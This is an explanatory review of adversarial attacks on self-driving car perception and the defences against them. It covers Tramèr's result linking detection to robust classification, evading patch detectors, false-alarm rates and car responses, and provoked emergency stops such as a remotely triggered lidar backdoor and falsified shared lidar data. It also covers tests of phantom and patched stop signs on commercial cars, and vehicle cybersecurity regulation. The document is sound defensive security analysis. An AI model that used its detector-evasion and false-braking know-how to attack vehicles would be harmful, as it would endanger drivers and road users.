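Detecting an attack seems easier than recovering the right label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it seems. Suppose a detector labels a clean image x correctly without an alarm. For every image within a distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Anyone can then turn it into a classifier that gives the correct label for every image within ε/2 of x:

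1. Run the detector on the image. If there is no alarm, return its label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of this one until one raises no alarm, and return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image x lies within ε/2 of the attacked image and raises no alarm. If the search finds a different image first, that image's label is still correct. Both x and the image found are within ε/2 of the attacked image, so they are at most ε apart. Within ε of x, the detector either raises an alarm or gives the correct label, and the image found raised no alarm.

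Tramèr used this result to check the claims for 14 published detectors. One reportedly handled 75% of images correctly for changes of up to 2.9, measured as Euclidean distance. That would imply a classifier that is right 75% of the time for changes of up to 1.45, when the best known classifier managed 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers better than any then known, yet none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. More likely, a stronger attack would defeat the detectors, as had already happened to several of them.

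Certified defences closely matched the theory. A detector certified against changes of up to 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 37%, and a classifier certified against changes of up to 4/255 had 39%.

The theorem does not rule out a fast detector that gives no one a fast classifier, because the search in step 2 would take far too long for a real network. Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power, which would make such a detector surprising, but he does not prove this. The factor of two also leaves detection an advantage, because a detector can handle changes twice as large.

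More importantly for cars, the theorem does not cover limits on patch size. The proof adds two distances, but two small patches in opposite corners of an image do not fit inside one patch of twice the size. The argument does work if the distance is the number of patches. A detector that withstood any two patches of a given size would then imply a slow classifier that withstood any one patch of that size. This result does not apply to a detector built for single patches.

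Sensor checks also weaken the result. The theorem still applies to a detector that also uses lidar, as long as the attacker changes only the camera image. But the robust classifier it implies would use lidar too, and such a classifier would be unsurprising. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt claims of near-perfect detection from a single image, but a weaker reason to doubt a comparison between independent sensors.

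### What hiding costs the attacker

Designers of defences for cars can reasonably argue that covert attacks are harder on the road than this record suggests. An attacker there cannot set every pixel, does not know exactly which frame the camera will record, and has to get past several checks at once. Evading detection may also leave the attack too weak to work. Patches designed to evade Z-Mask or SpaNN, for example, lost much of their effect on the perception network.

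Carlini and Wagner found that evading a detector required more noticeable changes to simple images, but not to more complex ones. On handwritten digits, evading one detector raised the average size of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people could begin to notice it. On small colour photographs, evading another detector raised it only from 0.169 to 0.227, and the altered images still looked identical to the originals. Road scenes are much larger and more varied than either, so an attacker who controls the digital image may need only a slightly larger perturbation to evade a detector.

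An attacker outside the car usually faces more constraints. Metzen and colleagues made a single perturbation for all images, which disturbed the background, while their perturbations tailored to single images hardly did. Projections faded in daylight, and TPatch needed a sound source close to the camera. These limits are physical, so they apply even to an attacker who knows the defence. Better equipment can ease them, but it is also larger and easier to see.

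Combining checks helps most when they use different information. If three checks each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, the figure stays at 20%. Entropy, edge agreement and overlapping crops all depend on the same camera image, so one perturbation might defeat all three. In the Qualcomm tests, an attack on two networks at once made their outputs agree more, although detection still worked well. Altering the camera image does not change a lidar measurement or a map entry, so the attacker would have to falsify that separately.

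The reply fails for attacks that gain nothing from looking strange. A written command works because the model can read it, and a phantom stop sign works because it looks like a stop sign. Looking ordinary weakens these attacks little or not at all. Not knowing the exact view also weakens them only a little. When Burbano and colleagues tested signs on a simulated drone looking for a landing place, a sign designed for many views succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 84% for signs tailored to a single view.

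On balance, the reply is convincing for printed patterns and projections that a car checks against other sensors and a map. It is much less convincing for detectors that use only the camera image, because most of the evidence for them comes from attacks built by the detectors' own designers. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences that had passed their designers' tests. Z-Mask and SpaNN may be harder to defeat, but outside teams would need to attack them determinedly, with printed patches and a moving car, to show this.

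## From an alarm to a safe reaction

When an attack detector raises an alarm, the driving software must then choose a response. It can ignore the suspicious object, give it less weight, wait for more frames, rely on other sensors, slow down, ask the driver to take over, or stop. Any of these may prevent an accident if the alarm is correct and cause one if it is false. The choice therefore depends on the share of alarms that are correct, which is much lower than a high detection rate suggests.

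### How often an alarm is right

A camera recording 10 frames per second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A detector with a false positive rate of 5%, the rate Klingner and colleagues used in their tests, would flag 1,800 clean frames in that time. At a rate of one in a million, it would flag one clean frame about every 28 hours of driving. A person who drives an hour a day might accept that, but 1,000 robotaxis driving 10 hours a day would still have 360 false alarms daily.

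Attacks are also rare. If a is the share of frames that an attacker has altered, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

Ta / (Ta + F(1 − a))

Suppose an attacker has altered one frame in a million, and the detector catches 99% of attacked frames and flags 0.1% of clean ones. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms for every true one. Catching every attack would hardly change this ratio, but cutting the false positive rate to one in a million would make about half the alarms true.

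### Waiting for more frames

A car can wait to react until several frames look suspicious. Suppose it divides 10-frame-per-second video into groups of five frames and raises an alarm if the detector flags at least three of them. If errors are independent, a 5% false positive rate per frame becomes 0.12% per group, or about 8 false alarms an hour instead of 1,800. A detector that catches 90% of attacked frames would catch 99% of attacked groups.

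But successive frames show almost the same scene, so their errors are not independent. A wet lens or an odd poster that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from lasting causes like these, which trigger the alarm in every frame while they are present. These causes alone would trigger alarms in 36 groups an hour, while isolated errors would do so in about 6. The driver would experience the 36 as a smaller number of long alarms. Misses also persist from frame to frame.

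Waiting for the five-frame vote also takes half a second. Nassi and colleagues showed a Tesla a stop sign for that long, so the vote would end at about the time the sign vanished.

An attacker may also keep the number of alarms close to normal. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack on a vehicle's internal network instead of its camera. The attack kept the vehicle outside its lane for 9.21 of 9.6 seconds. Two detectors that flag 1% of normal data flagged only 2.1% and 1.6% of the attacked data. If a camera-based detector flagged 1% of clean frames and 2.1% of attacked ones, with independent errors, the difference would take roughly 740 frames, or 74 seconds, to stand out from chance. Over that many frames, it would flag about 7 if they were clean and 16 if they were attacked.

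### What each reaction risks

| Reaction | When it helps | Harm if the alarm is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the object | The object is fake | The car ignores a real sign or person |
| Give it less weight | The evidence is mixed | The car reacts too weakly |
| Wait for more frames | The attack is brief | The car brakes late |
| Rely on other sensors | Only the camera is affected | The car loses sign text and light colours |
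| Slow down | The car needs time to check | A following car may hit it |
| Hand over to the driver | The driver is alert | The driver may be startled or learn to ignore alarms |
| Stop | The car can no longer perceive the road | The car blocks traffic or stops somewhere dangerous |

Ignoring an object requires the strongest evidence. If driving on towards a real pedestrian is 1,000 times as harmful as braking for a fake one, ignoring the pedestrian is the better choice only when the chance that it is fake exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. An alarm that is right once in 1,000 times is far below this threshold. Ignoring objects also doesn't help against an attack that hides a real one, because the car detects no object to ignore.

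A graded reaction does less damage when the alarm is wrong. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine three warning signs into a risk score: a gap between the planned and actual path, a short time to collision, and unusual lidar data. The score is

R = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

where each r is a warning sign between 0 and 1, and the weights w add up to 1. The system smooths the score over time. When the score is high, the system mixes the planned command a with a safer command s, such as braking or a speed limit:

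command = (1 − α)a + αs

The mixing factor α is the weight given to the safer command, and it grows with the risk. For example, if α is 0.25, a planner request to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and a safer command to brake at 3 metres per second squared cancel out, so the car holds its speed. A person can override the result at any time.

Whether one clear warning sign is enough to raise the score, as Wasif and colleagues argue, depends on the weights. If the three weights are equal, a single sign at its maximum gives a score of only 0.33, and all three signs at their maximum give 0.70.

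In simulation, false lidar obstacles caused a collision or made the car leave the road in 11% of cases. This figure excludes needless braking, which is often the attacker's goal. A false obstacle ahead also shortens the apparent time to collision, which raises the risk score and may make the car brake harder.

The car can also switch to a backup system. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted fallback module takes control as soon as a detector reports a problem with the primary module. Frequent false alarms would make the car keep switching between the two, and the fallback would have to drive well in ordinary traffic. Cleaning the images only after an alarm carries a similar risk, because the random changes tested by Chen and colleagues distorted distances even in nearly clean images.

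Backup sensors also produce errors. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* covers a 2026 recall of more than 6,000 trucks. The trucks' radar software could revert to a wrong mounting position, register vehicles in the next lane as being in the truck's path, and brake for them.

### Braking for nothing

False braking has caused crashes. In May 2026, Hyundai's *Dealer Notification Recall Campaign 302* warned that over-sensitive front-camera software could cause sudden braking. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of rear-end crashes with four alleged injuries, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026). That is about one crash per 94 reports, but the crash rate per false braking event is probably lower because many drivers never file a report. A US investigation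 into false emergency braking in heavy trucks had collected 24 crash reports, one involving a death, according to Land Line.

Milder braking seems less dangerous. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator closed an investigation into nearly 695,000 Teslas that slowed down unexpectedly. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulator found the safety risk was low and that recorded incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to three so far in 2026. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph without stopping, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). Complaints had increased when Tesla dropped radar and relied on cameras alone, but they also increased after publicity about a related recall, so it is unclear whether removing radar caused the problem.

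None of these cases involved an attack, but they suggest that a car should slow down gently when an alarm is doubtful and brake hard only if a second source confirms the danger.

Stopping can still be safer than driving on when the car has lost information it needs. In *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding*, Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026) simulated automated cars that relied on radio messages to know whether a traffic light was red. An attacker blocked the messages by flooding the channel with junk data. After half a second without a message, the cars took another second to switch over, then either braked gently to a stop before the junction or kept driving using their own sensors.

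The attack increased red-light running by a factor of 1.7 among cars that kept driving, but the increase was not statistically significant among cars that stopped. The simulated cars could not recognise a red light with their cameras, so a real car that kept driving might do better. Stopping is also much more dangerous on a motorway than at a junction, where it is normal.

Even without an attacker, only 26% of messages arrived when 90% of vehicles were connected, because the channel was so crowded. At the same delivery rate, cars ran red lights about equally often whether congestion or an attack caused the losses. A car therefore needs to react safely to missing information even if it cannot tell what caused the loss.

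### Alarms that an attacker provokes

If a car stops whenever its detector raises an alarm, an attacker can stop it by triggering one. A garish pattern that any patch detector would flag may be enough, even if it doesn't fool the perception network. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis even more simply, by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes a more technical version, with malicious software hidden in a lidar sensor. A signal sent from about 30 metres away activated the software and cut off the lidar data. A real autonomous vehicle then made an emergency stop that looked just like one caused by an ordinary fault. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker falsified lidar data that vehicles share with each other. In a closed-loop simulation, this caused false braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. The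 cars lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half their speed, within a second.

The paper's attack detector caught the falsified data in all 22 runs. But detection helps here only if the car then discards the falsified data. If the car stops instead, the attacker gets the same result with or without the detector.

Anyone can already stop a cautious car by stepping in front of it. Deliberately triggering false alarms adds most to the danger when it works at motorway speed, from a distance, or on many cars at once, as a pattern on a billboard might. A carmaker could limit the harm by having the car slow only gradually after a camera alarm and return to normal driving once it has passed the suspicious object. Reports from several cars at the same spot would help the operator find the cause.

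### When a fooled network does not fool the car

An error in a network's output may not change how the car drives. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with five published attacks and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres to 4 metres away. They measured how often object detectors recognised each sign at each distance, then used those rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller.

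Four of the attacks hid the sign in 41% to 71% of frames on average, and the fifth in 5%. Yet the car did not cross the stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 mph. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one attack, the object detector still recognised the sign in 90% of frames from 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker was already following the sign when the car needed to brake.

Later attacks, designed around the distances at which the car has to decide, raised the share of runs in which it crossed the line by around 70 percentage points. The failure of the earlier attacks is therefore weak evidence that cars are safe. The simulation may also have favoured the car, because it dropped detections at random. Real misses tend to come several in a row, which a tracker handles less well.

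The same group later tested commercial cars in the study that found 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car ineffective. Wang and colleagues presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks the attacks were not designed for, but the rate on the commercial cars was 6.7%. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car model, and each worked in all three attempts.

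To test the cars' memory, the team showed each one a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory. Some published hiding attacks had reported success rates of 50% to 90%, but these rates fell to 6.6% or less when the team took this memory into account.

However, memory cannot explain every failed attack. The attacks fooled only one model, which did keep signs in memory, and all of them failed against the only model that did not. Differences between the makers' networks probably matter too.

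The tests also took place at 5 mph, the speed limit in the rooftop car park the team used. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The test cars therefore had about six times as many chances to recognise the sign, which may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. The team judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so the results do not show how the cars would have braked.

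If a car has already stored a phantom stop sign in memory, an alarm half a second later achieves nothing unless the car also deletes the stored sign. But a false alarm could then make the car delete a real one. One compromise is to keep a suspicious stop sign in memory and slow down, then delete it only if a map or a closer view shows that there is no sign.

Other closed-loop tests confirm that perception errors do not reliably predict accidents. In the AD² study by Sahu and colleagues, one driving agent scored higher under some attacks than it did with no attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found a similar effect when it altered the text given to driving models that reason in words. Some changes prevented one kind of incident but caused another, and the danger varied between models.

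### Emergency braking, drivers and limits on commands

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested what ordinary safety features can do once an attack has fooled the network. They ran OpenPilot in a simulator, where the car approached slower traffic at 50 mph. To imitate patches, they changed the network's outputs by amounts taken from earlier studies. One attack added 10 to 38 metres to the estimated distance to the car ahead, another altered the curve of the planned path by 3%, and a third did both.

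Automatic emergency braking relies on the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. At 50 mph, the simulated system started braking when this time fell below 5.9 seconds and braked fully below 2.3 seconds. If the car ahead is 18 metres away and travelling at 30 mph, the closing speed is 8.9 metres per second and the time to collision is 2.0 seconds, so the system should brake fully. If an attack adds 38 metres to the estimated distance, the time appears to be 6.3 seconds and the system does not brake at all.

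Without any safety features, every attacked run and 12 of the 120 runs without an attack ended in an accident. Most of the accidents without an attack happened when the car ahead braked suddenly. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination of safety features prevented. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react, and the command checks blocked acceleration above 2 metres per second squared and braking above 3.5.

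| Safety features | Attack on distance | Attack on steering | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking, using attacked camera data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking, using an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command checks | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command checks and independent emergency braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The independent sensor made the biggest difference. Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by false distances when it used data from its own sensor, but fewer than one in five when it used the attacked data. Safety features like this respond to danger, so the car did not have to recognise the attack. They did much less against steering attacks, because braking does not return a car to its lane.

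Combining safety features sometimes prevented fewer accidents. Against the double attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding command checks and emergency braking reduced this to 52%. The researchers blame emergency braking, which had priority over the driver. But emergency braking cannot be the whole explanation, because the driver and command checks without it prevented only 38%. The checks may also have interfered with the driver's efforts to avoid a crash.

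Drivers have little time to help. When the simulated driver reacted in one second, 78% of steering accidents were avoided, compared with 40% at 3.5 seconds. At 50 mph, a car travels 78 metres in 3.5 seconds. A driver who has had many false alarms may react even more slowly, and a robotaxi may have no driver at all.

The team also tried a learned backup controller, which received correct sensor data during the attack. Under the distance attack, it cut the share of runs that ended in a collision with the car ahead from 82.5% to 1.7%. But even with correct data, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of runs, up from 17.5%.

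These percentages apply only to simulated attacks that always changed the network's output and to a driver who followed fixed rules. The study did not measure how often the safety features would intervene needlessly on ordinary roads. Its results are stronger evidence for independent emergency braking than for any exact figure about human drivers.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle in countries that apply it. An annex to the version in the Official Journal of the European Union lists threats and corresponding protective measures. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack routes in this annex, including attacks on servers, communication channels and external connections. In April 2026, Britain proposed changes to this list covering false messages, malicious code and denial of service, according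 to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026).

Manufacturers use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet the regulation. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* explains that they have to analyse the threats to each vehicle type, keep the analysis up to date, and test their protective measures, for example by trying to break in. A manufacturer could include patches and phantoms in this work. But a patch on a stop sign requires no break-in, so a test programme built around computer intrusion could easily miss it.

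Two other standards, neither of them a law, deal with safety. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera mistakes an advertisement for a road sign. It excludes deliberate attacks, which security standards cover, so a picture of a stop sign can fall under ISO 21448 if it misleads the car by accident and under ISO/SAE 21434 if it is an attack. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

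The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's research centre give more specific advice in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021). They recommend testing AI models against altered inputs throughout a vehicle's life, because updates and new data can change how the models behave. They also call for plans to handle incidents and distribute fixes. This is the clearest call for adversarial testing among these documents, but it is not binding.

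In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management, use credible tests, monitor their cars in service and record safety data. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems, the kind tested in most of the road experiments with phantoms and patches.

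None of these rules, as described here, requires a standard test with patches, phantoms or altered camera images. Whether a car is tested against these attacks therefore depends largely on its manufacturer's own risk analysis and on the authority that approves it.

### What carmakers disclose, and attacks on public roads

Outsiders can do little to check which defences a car has. Wang and colleagues note that commercial sign recognition is closed to the public and that there is no general way to reverse-engineer it. They discovered the cars' memory for signs only by experiment. They told the maker of the vulnerable car about the attacks, but their agreement with the companies prevents them from naming the model, so buyers cannot learn from the study which car it was.

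This secrecy makes attacks slightly harder to design, but it also keeps other researchers from testing the defences. A carmaker could keep its software secret and still publish its false alarm rate, the kinds of attack it tests against and what the car does after an alarm.

In 2021, Dede and colleagues wrote that the known attacks on AI in cars came from theory and controlled experiments. The tests that Nassi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues ran on real cars were also staged by researchers. In San Francisco, people deliberately used cones to cause disruption on public roads, but the cones worked because they were obvious, not because a crafted image fooled a network.

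A lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. A driver whose car brakes for a phantom image flashed on a billboard for half a second would probably report a software fault, and the billboard would show an ordinary advertisement by the time anyone checked. The recorders that the new UN rules require could help investigators only if they keep the camera images. A log that lists just the detected objects would include a stop sign but not the fact that it was on a billboard.
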